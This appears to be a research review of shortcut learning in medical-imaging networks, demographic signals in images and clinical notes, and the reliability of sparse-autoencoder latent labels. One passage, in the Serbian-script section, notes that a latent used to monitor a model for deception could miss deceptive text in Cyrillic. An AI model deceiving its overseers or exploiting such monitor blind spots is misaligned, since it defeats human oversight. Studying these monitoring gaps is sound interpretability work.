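Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on COVID-19 images from one source and images without COVID-19 from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 NIH images. They also built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, hoping its sources would be more alike.

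On new images from the same sources, the AUC was above 0.99 for both datasets. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

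To see what the networks relied on, they made saliency maps. A saliency map is a copy of the image in which colour shows how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The method they used, Expected Gradients, works as follows:

1. Take a comparison image x′, in this case a training image without COVID-19.
2. Blend it part of the way towards the patient's image x.
3. Measure how much the network's output f would change if pixel i became slightly brighter. This is the gradient.
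4. Multiply the gradient by the difference in that pixel's brightness between the two images.
5. Repeat with many comparison images and degrees of blending, and average the results.

As a formula, the score of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

where α, the degree of blending, varies between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in the patient's image and 0.1 in the comparison images, and that the gradient is always 2. Its score is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. A pixel with the same brightness in every image would score 0, however sensitive the network was to it.

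The map shows which pixels are important, but a person has to work out what they show and whether it matters. In some of DeGrave and colleagues' maps, the lungs were bright, as one would hope. In others, the brightest areas were letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn for a journal figure, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Anyone can recognise an arrow, but it takes a radiologist to know that doctors do not routinely use the diaphragm or the heart's outline to assess COVID-19, and that both can look different when the patient's position or the direction of the X-ray beam changes.

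A saliency map that highlights the lungs can also mislead a radiologist, because the network might be responding to image quality there. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A difference in sharpness may affect the whole image, leaving no particular spot for a saliency map to highlight.

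DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested their reading of the maps by editing images. They swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The marker from the COVID-19 image raised the other image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the effect was rarely as large. Shoulders tended to appear at the top edge of COVID-19 images, and moving them to the top corners of an image without COVID-19 raised its log-odds by about 6.5.

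These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because they show that the marker changed the prediction. Testing at another hospital would not always reveal a shortcut. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could still work there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

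A systematic review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital contribute images from patients with and without the disease. They also want clinicians to help design the studies and identify possible confounders.

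### Looking for a shortcut nobody has described

DeGrave and colleagues already had good reason to suspect a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanation methods would alert someone who had no such suspicion. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

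The researchers created the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a signal to the training images of every child who had not reached puberty: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They used similar methods on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

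They then checked that each network had really learned the shortcut, using what they call the spurious score:

spurious score = P(the network predicts class j after someone adds the signal | it did not predict j before)

Here j is the class whose training images had the signal. If adding the tag to 100 hand X-rays of older children makes the network classify 90 of them as "before puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

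They tested four ways of making saliency maps and scored the visual similarity between maps, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. For a network that relied on a spurious tag, the ideal map of a tagged image would highlight only the tag. On the hand X-rays, the real maps from these networks scored 0.65 to 0.81 against this ideal, so someone who already suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could have raised a false alarm about a sound network.

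An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. For these images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks, where high similarity would mean that the faulty network looked normal. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, so the maps from those three differed between the networks. This difference would hardly help the engineer, who has no normal network for comparison and cannot see a tag highlighted in an image that does not contain one. With the blurred background, none of the four methods worked reliably even when the researchers knew what to look for.

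Two other types of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but scores for other concepts did not reveal that the model relied on the tag or the stripes. Influence functions rank training images by how much they affected a prediction, which helped only when the researchers chose a test image containing the signal.

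Two hundred people said whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives median ratings for the networks that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a saliency map) | 3 | 3 |
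| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty network. The task involved dogs, so we can't infer from the result how radiologists would do with X-rays. Radiologists have seen many hospital tags and might think of them without a hint, but they would not have this advantage with a feature that no radiologist can see.

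### Race in the image

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, although radiologists generally assume that they themselves cannot. They trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race, and included only Asian, Black and white patients. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other collections. Networks also identified race in chest CT scans from other sources (AUC 0.87 and 0.90) and in mammograms (0.81).

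The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were detecting.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the image | 0.94 to 0.96 |
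| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 at most |

The researchers could not trace the signal to one part of the body either. In most cases, the networks did almost as well on a ninth of the image as on the whole. They still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and they did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

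These tests make a single simple explanation unlikely, but they don't rule out a combination of many small differences, as Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge. Body-mass index is a crude summary of a body, and an X-ray shows much more of its shape. The method for removing bone may have left some behind. In the paper's tables, a network trained on data in which diseases were equally common across races had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest, or balancing the data may have left too few images for good training.

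How hospitals take the images could also matter. Networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital still recognised race, and Gichoya and colleagues assume that two of the hospitals imaged everyone in the same way. But Zech and colleagues discovered only by accident that the scanners at Mount Sinai differed between departments. If patients of different races tend to go through different departments, an image could contain signs of the department that took it, and those signs would correlate with race.

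The answer may also depend on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex well but race less accurately, and the race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks were recognising known confounders that differ between racial groups. An earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), reported an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race from a small set of chest X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues think may be due to how the network was trained. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

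### Health insurance in a normal X-ray

Predicting insurance from an X-ray is more surprising than predicting race, because insurance is a contract and not a property of the body. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish Americans with private insurance from those with public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare). They used only X-rays with no abnormal findings or medical devices, and they excluded patients 65 and over because nearly all Americans that age have Medicare.

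The best network predicted the insurance labels with an AUC of 0.70 on 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 0.68 on a smaller collection from Stanford. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, the AUC fell to 0.50, so the training procedure alone did not produce the result. The signal was spread across the image, with somewhat more of it in the upper two thirds.

Age, sex and race did not seem to explain the result. The best model that used only these three reached 0.59, and a network trained only on white patients in Boston still reached 0.70. But the first model received age in three bands, with everyone from 50 to 64 in the same one. Networks can estimate age from X-rays quite precisely. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* also predicted insurance, with an AUC of 0.70, and found that its network focused on the edges of bones and joints, possibly as a sign of age.

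Chen and colleagues treat insurance as a proxy for socioeconomic status and suggest that stress, nutrition and access to care may leave faint traces in the body. That is possible, but "public insurance" covers two different groups. Medicaid is mainly for people on low incomes, while Americans under 65 usually get Medicare because of a long-term disability or kidney failure. A network that distinguished publicly insured patients from privately insured ones might therefore be detecting chronic illness as well as poverty, even in X-rays that a radiologist would call normal. Training a separate network for each programme would help to separate the two effects.

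Chen and colleagues also argue that differences between hospitals cannot fully explain the signal, because it was strongest in the data from a single hospital. The scanners at Mount Sinai are a reason to doubt this argument too, since one hospital can have many machines and departments, and privately insured patients may use them in different proportions from other patients.

### Detecting race and using it

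All of these researchers trained networks specifically to predict race or insurance. Their results show that the images contain this information. We need other evidence to tell whether a network trained to detect pneumonia has learned to represent race and, separately, whether race affects its diagnoses.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The images contain information about race | A network trained to predict race succeeds on new patients |
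| A pneumonia network encodes race | A simple classifier can predict race from the pneumonia network's internal activations |
| The pneumonia network uses race | Its diagnoses change when someone alters only the information about race |

The last row uses the definition of a sensitive feature from *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022). An auditor compares pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature and counts how often the model's predictions differ within a pair. If they ever do, the model is sensitive to that feature. DeGrave and colleagues came close to this ideal when they changed the side markers and left the lungs unchanged.

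Nobody can yet do the same with race in an X-ray, because nobody knows which pixels to change. Researchers could instead remove the directions inside the network that predict race and see whether its diagnoses change. But those directions might also carry information about age, body shape or disease, so a change in the diagnoses could come from losing any of that information.

Gichoya and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write that networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. They combine two results, that networks can recognise race and that diagnostic networks make more errors for some groups. The second is well documented. In *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 findings, and how often the networks caught a finding in patients who had it differed by sex,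 age, race and type of insurance. Later work by Seyyed-Kalantari, which Gichoya and colleagues cite, found that such networks would wrongly declare Black and female patients healthy more often than white and male patients.

However, a classifier can make unequal errors across racial groups without using race. Suppose a network gives each image a score and flags everything above 0.5. It flags 90% of the sick patients in one group but only 75% in another, because scores in the second group are slightly lower for sick and healthy patients alike, perhaps due to an older scanner. The network could still rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well within each group. The AUCs would then be the same, and a lower threshold for the second group would close the gap. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers chest X-rays and skin images among others, attributes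 differences between groups to this kind of shared decision threshold.

Using race can also make a model's errors more equal across racial groups, as the race multiplier did for the kidney formula in the 2021 test data. An X-ray network's error rates, whether equal or unequal, therefore don't prove whether it uses race.

The errors matter to patients whatever their cause. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers could stop a network from recognising race, since networks still recognised it after almost every change the team made to the images. They recommend measuring each network's performance separately by race, sex and age. Hospitals can do this without knowing how a network recognises race, but only if their image collections record the race that patients report.

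## How language-model features get their labels, tested in Serbian

In an X-ray network, a direction that predicts race may also carry information about age or disease. Language-model researchers have a similar problem, and many use sparse autoencoders to separate the mixture. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of latents, each an unnamed candidate for a feature the model has learned. There are too many to read by hand, so a language model usually writes a short label for each one, such as "Olympic athletes" or "references to coffee". People then rely on these labels to find latents, steer a model or check what it is doing.

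### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder calculates the activation of every latent, using ReLU to replace negative values with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of x from the active latents. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results. Training sets the numbers in W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns the 3,584 numbers at one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 latents. Typically fewer than 1% of a sparse autoencoder's latents are active on any given input.

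A common version of the training objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds x. The second is the sum of all the activations, multiplied by λ. In an invented example, x is (1.2, 1.6) and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two latents together can rebuild x perfectly with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third can also do so alone, with an activation of 2. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.28 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so training favours the single latent.

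The loss has no term for human concepts, so a latent for any direction that recurs often enough will reduce it, whether that direction corresponds to a subject, a spelling or a pattern that nobody has a word for.

### From example texts to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a typical way to label latents:

1. Run the language model over about 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
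2. For each latent, pick 40 short passages that activate it, and mark the active tokens and their strength.
3. Show the passages to a second language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
4. Give the description to a language model that acts as judge, and test whether it can use the description to predict which other passages activate the latent.

The third step costs about $200 for a million latents. The choice of passages affects the label. Many labelling systems use only the passages that activate a latent most, which tends to give a short, specific label that misses the weaker activations. Using passages from across the whole range of activations gives a label that covers more cases but may be too vague to mean much.

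For the last step, many researchers use a detection score. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes free labelling software, explained the score in July 2024 with the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The test includes 50 passages that activate the latent, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages that do not. The judge reads the label and decides which passages should activate the latent. The score is the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages it gets right in the two groups. A judge that always answered "yes" would classify 50 of the 70 passages correctly, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

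In this invented example, 30 of the 50 activating passages contain "don't stop", 20 contain "won't stop", and the judge follows each label exactly. The table compares random passages with a harder set of 20 that contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "bus stop".

| Label | Activating passages right | Random passages right | Score | Harder passages right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 of 20 | 50% |
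| "Stop" after "don't" | 30 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 of 50 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 20 of 20 | 100% |

The first label is too broad, but it gets a perfect score on random passages because almost none of them contain "stop". On the harder passages, it does no better than guessing. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore uses sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. It reports that existing labels tend to be too broad and that these close sentences refute them more effectively. It also improves the labels by building each from several components and revising it repeatedly.

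EleutherAI tried the test in reverse by giving a language model only the label and asking it to write ten sentences that would activate the latent. For a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate the latent. The model may have written poor examples, or the label may have left out something about the context in which the latent activates.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

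A label like "diseases and conditions" suggests that the latent responds to diseases in any language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple rule converts one alphabet into the other, so a sentence can switch alphabets without changing its words.

Karne took 300 English sentences from news, educational and travel texts, along with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and translated the paraphrase into the other two languages. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length, then ran all these texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which latents were active at the last token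 of each.

Karne first tested whether sentences with the same meaning activate the same latents. The measure was the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. At one middle layer, an average text activated about 22 latents. If two texts each activate 22 latents and share 12, they activate 32 different latents in total, so their index is 12/32, or about 0.38.

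| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Meaning as well | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet their overlap was three times that of unrelated sentences and reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Many latents therefore respond to something like meaning. Karne found the same pattern using a different type of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company.

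Karne then looked at individual latents and their labels. The test used only latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a subject rather than a spelling or a language. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, and covered four of the model's 62 layers. The table shows how often a latent "missed" another version of the sentence, meaning it was not active on it.

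| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian sentences about 30% of the time, averaged over the two scripts, four times the rate for English paraphrases. Over all four layers, the Serbian rate was about two and a half times the English rate. Miss rates for the two scripts were almost equal at layer 16, but by layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Two smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern. Even so, the latents responded to Serbian much more often than to unrelated sentences, which they did not respond to 77% to 96% of the time.

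Karne suggests that the latents work best on the kinds of text the model saw most during training. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. Most Serbian on the web is in Latin script. These proportions fit the order of the miss rates, but Karne did not vary the training data, so other causes remain possible, such as tokenization. Gemma splits the same Serbian words into about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Karne found that this difference explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but did not check whether it explains the miss rates.

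### What counts as a miss

Karne warns that the way the latents were chosen exaggerates the gap between languages. Every latent in the test had already responded to the English original and the Russian paraphrase, so it was likely to respond to another English or Russian version too, an advantage Serbian did not have. If Karne had started with latents that respond to Serbian, English might have had more misses. The Serbian miss rates relative to English and Russian are therefore upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, because neither script was used to select the latents.

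Karne also examined 60 of the misses by hand. The label described the latent's most activating texts at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the latent had missed. For example, one latent labelled "emergency preparedness" responded to the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not to the Serbian version in Cyrillic. Going by the label, one would not expect the latent to respond to this sentence in any language, so its response to the English version is the surprising result.

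The miss rates therefore mainly measure whether a latent behaves consistently across languages, and are weaker evidence of whether its label is accurate. Karne's other checks support this, since the results hardly changed when Gemini's labels replaced Claude's, or when Karne put back the latents whose labels were about spelling or language. A miss also shows only that the latent was inactive at the last token. It might have been active at the relevant word earlier in the sentence, or a more general latent might have taken its place.

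Still, a reader cannot tell from the label "diseases and conditions" that the latent is less reliable in Serbian. Karne imagines an auditor who uses a latent for deception to monitor a model. If the latent works well in English but poorly in Serbian Cyrillic, the auditor could miss deceptive text in Cyrillic and would never find out by testing only English. Karne proposes writing labels from examples in several languages, or adding a warning when a latent responds inconsistently to equivalent texts. The same reasoning applies to specialised text, so anyone who plans to use a latent on clinical notes can have it relabelled from clinical notes.

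### Coffee and coffins

A latent may also respond to letters when its label describes a subject. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines latents from Llama 3.1 8B, including one in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee". It is active on the token "coff", and so also on the word "coffin". To test this by steering, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, in which five people lowered something. Normally the model continued with "coffin", but when they strongly suppressed the latent, it avoided that word and used others such as "casket". The model could still write about the object, so the latent had more to do with the spelling than with coffee or funerals.

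A detection score could easily miss this error. If two of the 50 activating passages mentioned coffins and the other 48 mentioned coffee, the label "references to coffee" would be correct for 48 of the 50 and for all 20 random passages, giving a score of 98%.

Other labels in the study failed in similar ways. A latent for "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals". One labelled as relating to exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded to photographic exposure, and suppressing the latent removed the word "exposure" from a text about cameras. A latent for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not to "coffee" alone. Another, labelled as relating to climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

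The researchers say their examples are not representative, and they also found latents that worked well. A different coffee latent, in layer 18, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. They argue that a method for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. That argument is reasonable for someone who depends on one particular latent, but it does not establish what share of labels are wrong.

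### One label for 101 latents

Even an accurate label may not identify a single latent. In layer 18 of the Llama model, five latents had labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each label, the researchers chose ten words or phrases they expected to fit it best. For three of the five labels, a different coffee latent responded more strongly to those phrases than the latent with that label.

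In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often latents share a label in a public collection of 722 latents from two language models. Experts had labelled the latents by hand, using only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents had the same label as at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

McCann uses information theory to calculate how much a label narrows down the choice of latent. Identifying one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among 2^2.85, or about seven, equally likely latents.

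Detection scoring does not reveal this problem, because it tests each latent separately. The label "plural nouns" could score well for all 101 latents. McCann proposes a test that compares two similar latents. The judge sees one passage that activates only the first latent and one that activates only the second, and uses the first latent's label to pick the passage that activates that latent. If the label fits both latents equally well, the judge will be right only half the time.

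How much shared labels matter depends on the use. They are enough to show that a model keeps track of plurals in many places, but someone who wants to remove that information needs to know that there are 101 latents and how they differ. The experts had recorded some of the differences in separate notes, for example that one latent responded to plural nouns in algebra, but the short labels left them out. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap at least as much, but did not test any.

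### When "state" is missing from "sta"

Sometimes the label is accurate but the latent itself is flawed. Kim and colleagues describe a latent that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not to "state". A second latent responds only to "state". Each looks sensible alone, and a person has to compare them to see that the first has an arbitrary gap. The training objective can encourage such gaps because it may penalize one active latent for "state" less than two.

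Researchers call this incoherent splitting. Kim and colleagues built a program to help people find it and other problems, and three specialists used it on the 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each specialist examined a small number of latents or pairs, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Each specialist's results included few incoherent splits, with totals of 57, 18 and 42 latents.

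The specialists' totals for well-explained latents ranged from 45% to 51%. Most of the other latents were classed as having no coherent pattern, so no label could describe them well. These percentages are rough because each specialist gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 latents, and the classifier's extensions of their judgements agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers and a language model prepared.

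The order in which the specialists saw the evidence also affected their judgements. One specialist read the machine-written descriptions before the activating texts. For one latent, the descriptions suggested the word "missing", and the specialist rejected them after finding few matches in the texts. The specialist reversed the decision after noticing that the texts expressed the same idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted". This happened with three latents. The other two specialists looked at the texts first and did not have this problem.

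### Labels for what a latent does

All the labels so far describe what activates a latent. In a small language model, EleutherAI found a latent that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and the model writing the label failed to identify a pattern in them. When it was then given a list of the words the latent made more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself", it labelled the latent as related to female pronouns. A detection score is of little use here, because the judge has no reason to match a passage full of prepositions to that label.

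Intervention scoring tests this kind of label. Researchers let the language model write some text normally and some with the latent amplified. The judge then estimates how likely the label is, given each text:

score = average of log P(label | amplified text) − log P(label | normal text)

For example, if the judge gives the label a probability of 2% after the normal text and 8% after the amplified text, the score is ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.4. The researchers compare labels only at the same strength of amplification, because amplifying a latent strongly enough can make a model repeat one word endlessly, and any latent would then be easy to describe.

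Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work out a latent's role from its weights, without example texts. They multiply its encoder weights by the model's table of input tokens to see which tokens should activate it, and its decoder weights by the table of output tokens to see which tokens it should make more likely. They count a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar representations in the model, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models were semantic. That share depends on the cut-offs Liu and Deng chose, though it varied with depth in much the same way under other cut-offs.

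They then set individual latents to zero and measured the change in the model's output. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable latent from the same layer did. So the weights predict how these latents affect the output. But under this method, similar spelling can be mistaken for related meaning, as it was in the coffee label. One latent that passed has the top tokens "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share letters but no obvious concept.

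Liu and Deng also found latents that affect attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. Removing one of these latents changed the next layer's attention much more than removing a comparable latent did. A label like "legal documents" might correctly describe the texts that activate such a latent, but it would leave out the latent's effect on attention.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

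Labels are still useful as a first guess. EleutherAI found that language models' labels were similar to human-written ones, and nobody could search a million latents without an index. The risk is treating a label as established when nobody has tried to refute it.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to refute the label "reasoning". Other researchers had looked for "reasoning" latents by comparing activations on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. Such a latent might respond to reasoning, or just to phrases that often accompany it, such as "let me check" (an invented example). These phrases stay the same whether the topic is geometry or law, while the reasoning itself varies widely. Ma and colleagues argue mathematically that an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty can preserve such stable cues and lose the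 more varied parts of the behaviour.

The study tested this by inserting tokens into texts and by having a language model search for counterexamples. Some counterexamples were versions of reasoning texts that no longer activated the latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, another version of the study, adds that steering with these latents barely changed the model's benchmark performance. It concludes that, in the settings studied, sparse autoencoders can favour patterns that occur together with reasoning over reasoning itself. A latent labelled "reasoning" would then resemble an X-ray network that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs.

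A label that survives such attempts deserves more trust than one with only a high detection score. The tests cannot cover everything, since someone has to think of the right counterexample. A researcher who tried only English counterexamples would have missed the gaps in Serbian.

### Neurons instead of latents

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace how a model produces its output. Sparsity alone does not make a neuron easy to understand, but it may leave people with fewer neurons to examine than they expected.

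One clear advantage of neurons is that they are part of the language model itself. Latents come from a second network, and McCann cites research showing that nearly identical training runs can produce different latents. Using neurons avoids this source of error, including arbitrary splits like the one between "state" and the other "sta" words. But neurons don't come with labels either, and a person or a language model labelling one could see it respond to "coffee" forty times and still miss that it also responds to "coffin".

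## A feature for Black patients in clinical notes

Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of latents, labels one latent in Google's Gemma 2 2B "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that the same latent often responds to heart-valve replacements in hospital notes. They studied whether sparse autoencoders can show when a language model uses a patient's race, and whether switching off the right latents would stop it.

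The old label was reasonable for the text it was based on, which discussed drives that "should be replaced". The latent seems to respond to replacing a part, which in a hospital is usually a valve or a tube. Another latent, labelled as being about highway development, responds to the word "bypass", which in these notes means a new route for blood. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new labels from hospital discharge summaries. The vehicle latent's new label was "medical procedures, interventions, or replacements, often involving valves or other devices". This label is more useful to doctors, but it is as incomplete as the old one because it omits vehicles.

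Labels matter more when researchers use them to decide what to delete. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 200,000 notes from the same Boston hospital. A language model labelled each latent from clinical text and judged whether it was relevant or an artefact, such as a template or a line of separators. Mu and Chen then removed the contribution of every artefact latent while training the later layers to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital, which gave better predictions than ordinary training. But if the labelling model had mistaken valve surgery for vehicle repairs, the method could have deleted useful medical information.

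### Finding race in notes that rarely mention it

To find latents related to race, Ahsan and Wallace used discharge summaries of adults who had reported their race as white or as Black or African American, with one summary per patient. They applied the same procedure to two sizes of Gemma 2, called 2B and 9B:

1. Run each summary through the model and record the activations of about 16,000 latents in a middle layer.
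2. For each latent, keep only its highest activation anywhere in the summary.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the patient's race from these values, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Read the clinical labels of the latents with the largest weights.

This kind of simple classifier, trained on a model's activations, is called a probe. In both models, the label of the top latent referred to the term "African-American", and Ahsan and Wallace call it the Black latent. This latent alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

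Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so the probe could not rely on explicit mentions in every note. But these mentions may explain more of the result than the percentage suggests. If a tenth of the patients were Black and all the mentions were about them, 43% of Black patients' notes would mention race, and a latent that responded only to those mentions would have an AUC of about 0.71. If half of the patients were Black, such a latent could reach only 0.54. Ahsan and Wallace report the overall percentage but not how the mentions were divided between the two groups.

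The passages that activate the latent most strongly show that it responds to more than ethnic terms. In the smaller model it also responds to preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), and in the larger model to uterine fibroids. All three conditions are more common among Black patients. But in the larger model it also responds to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, that responds to a similar mixture, but they did not test its effect on the output.

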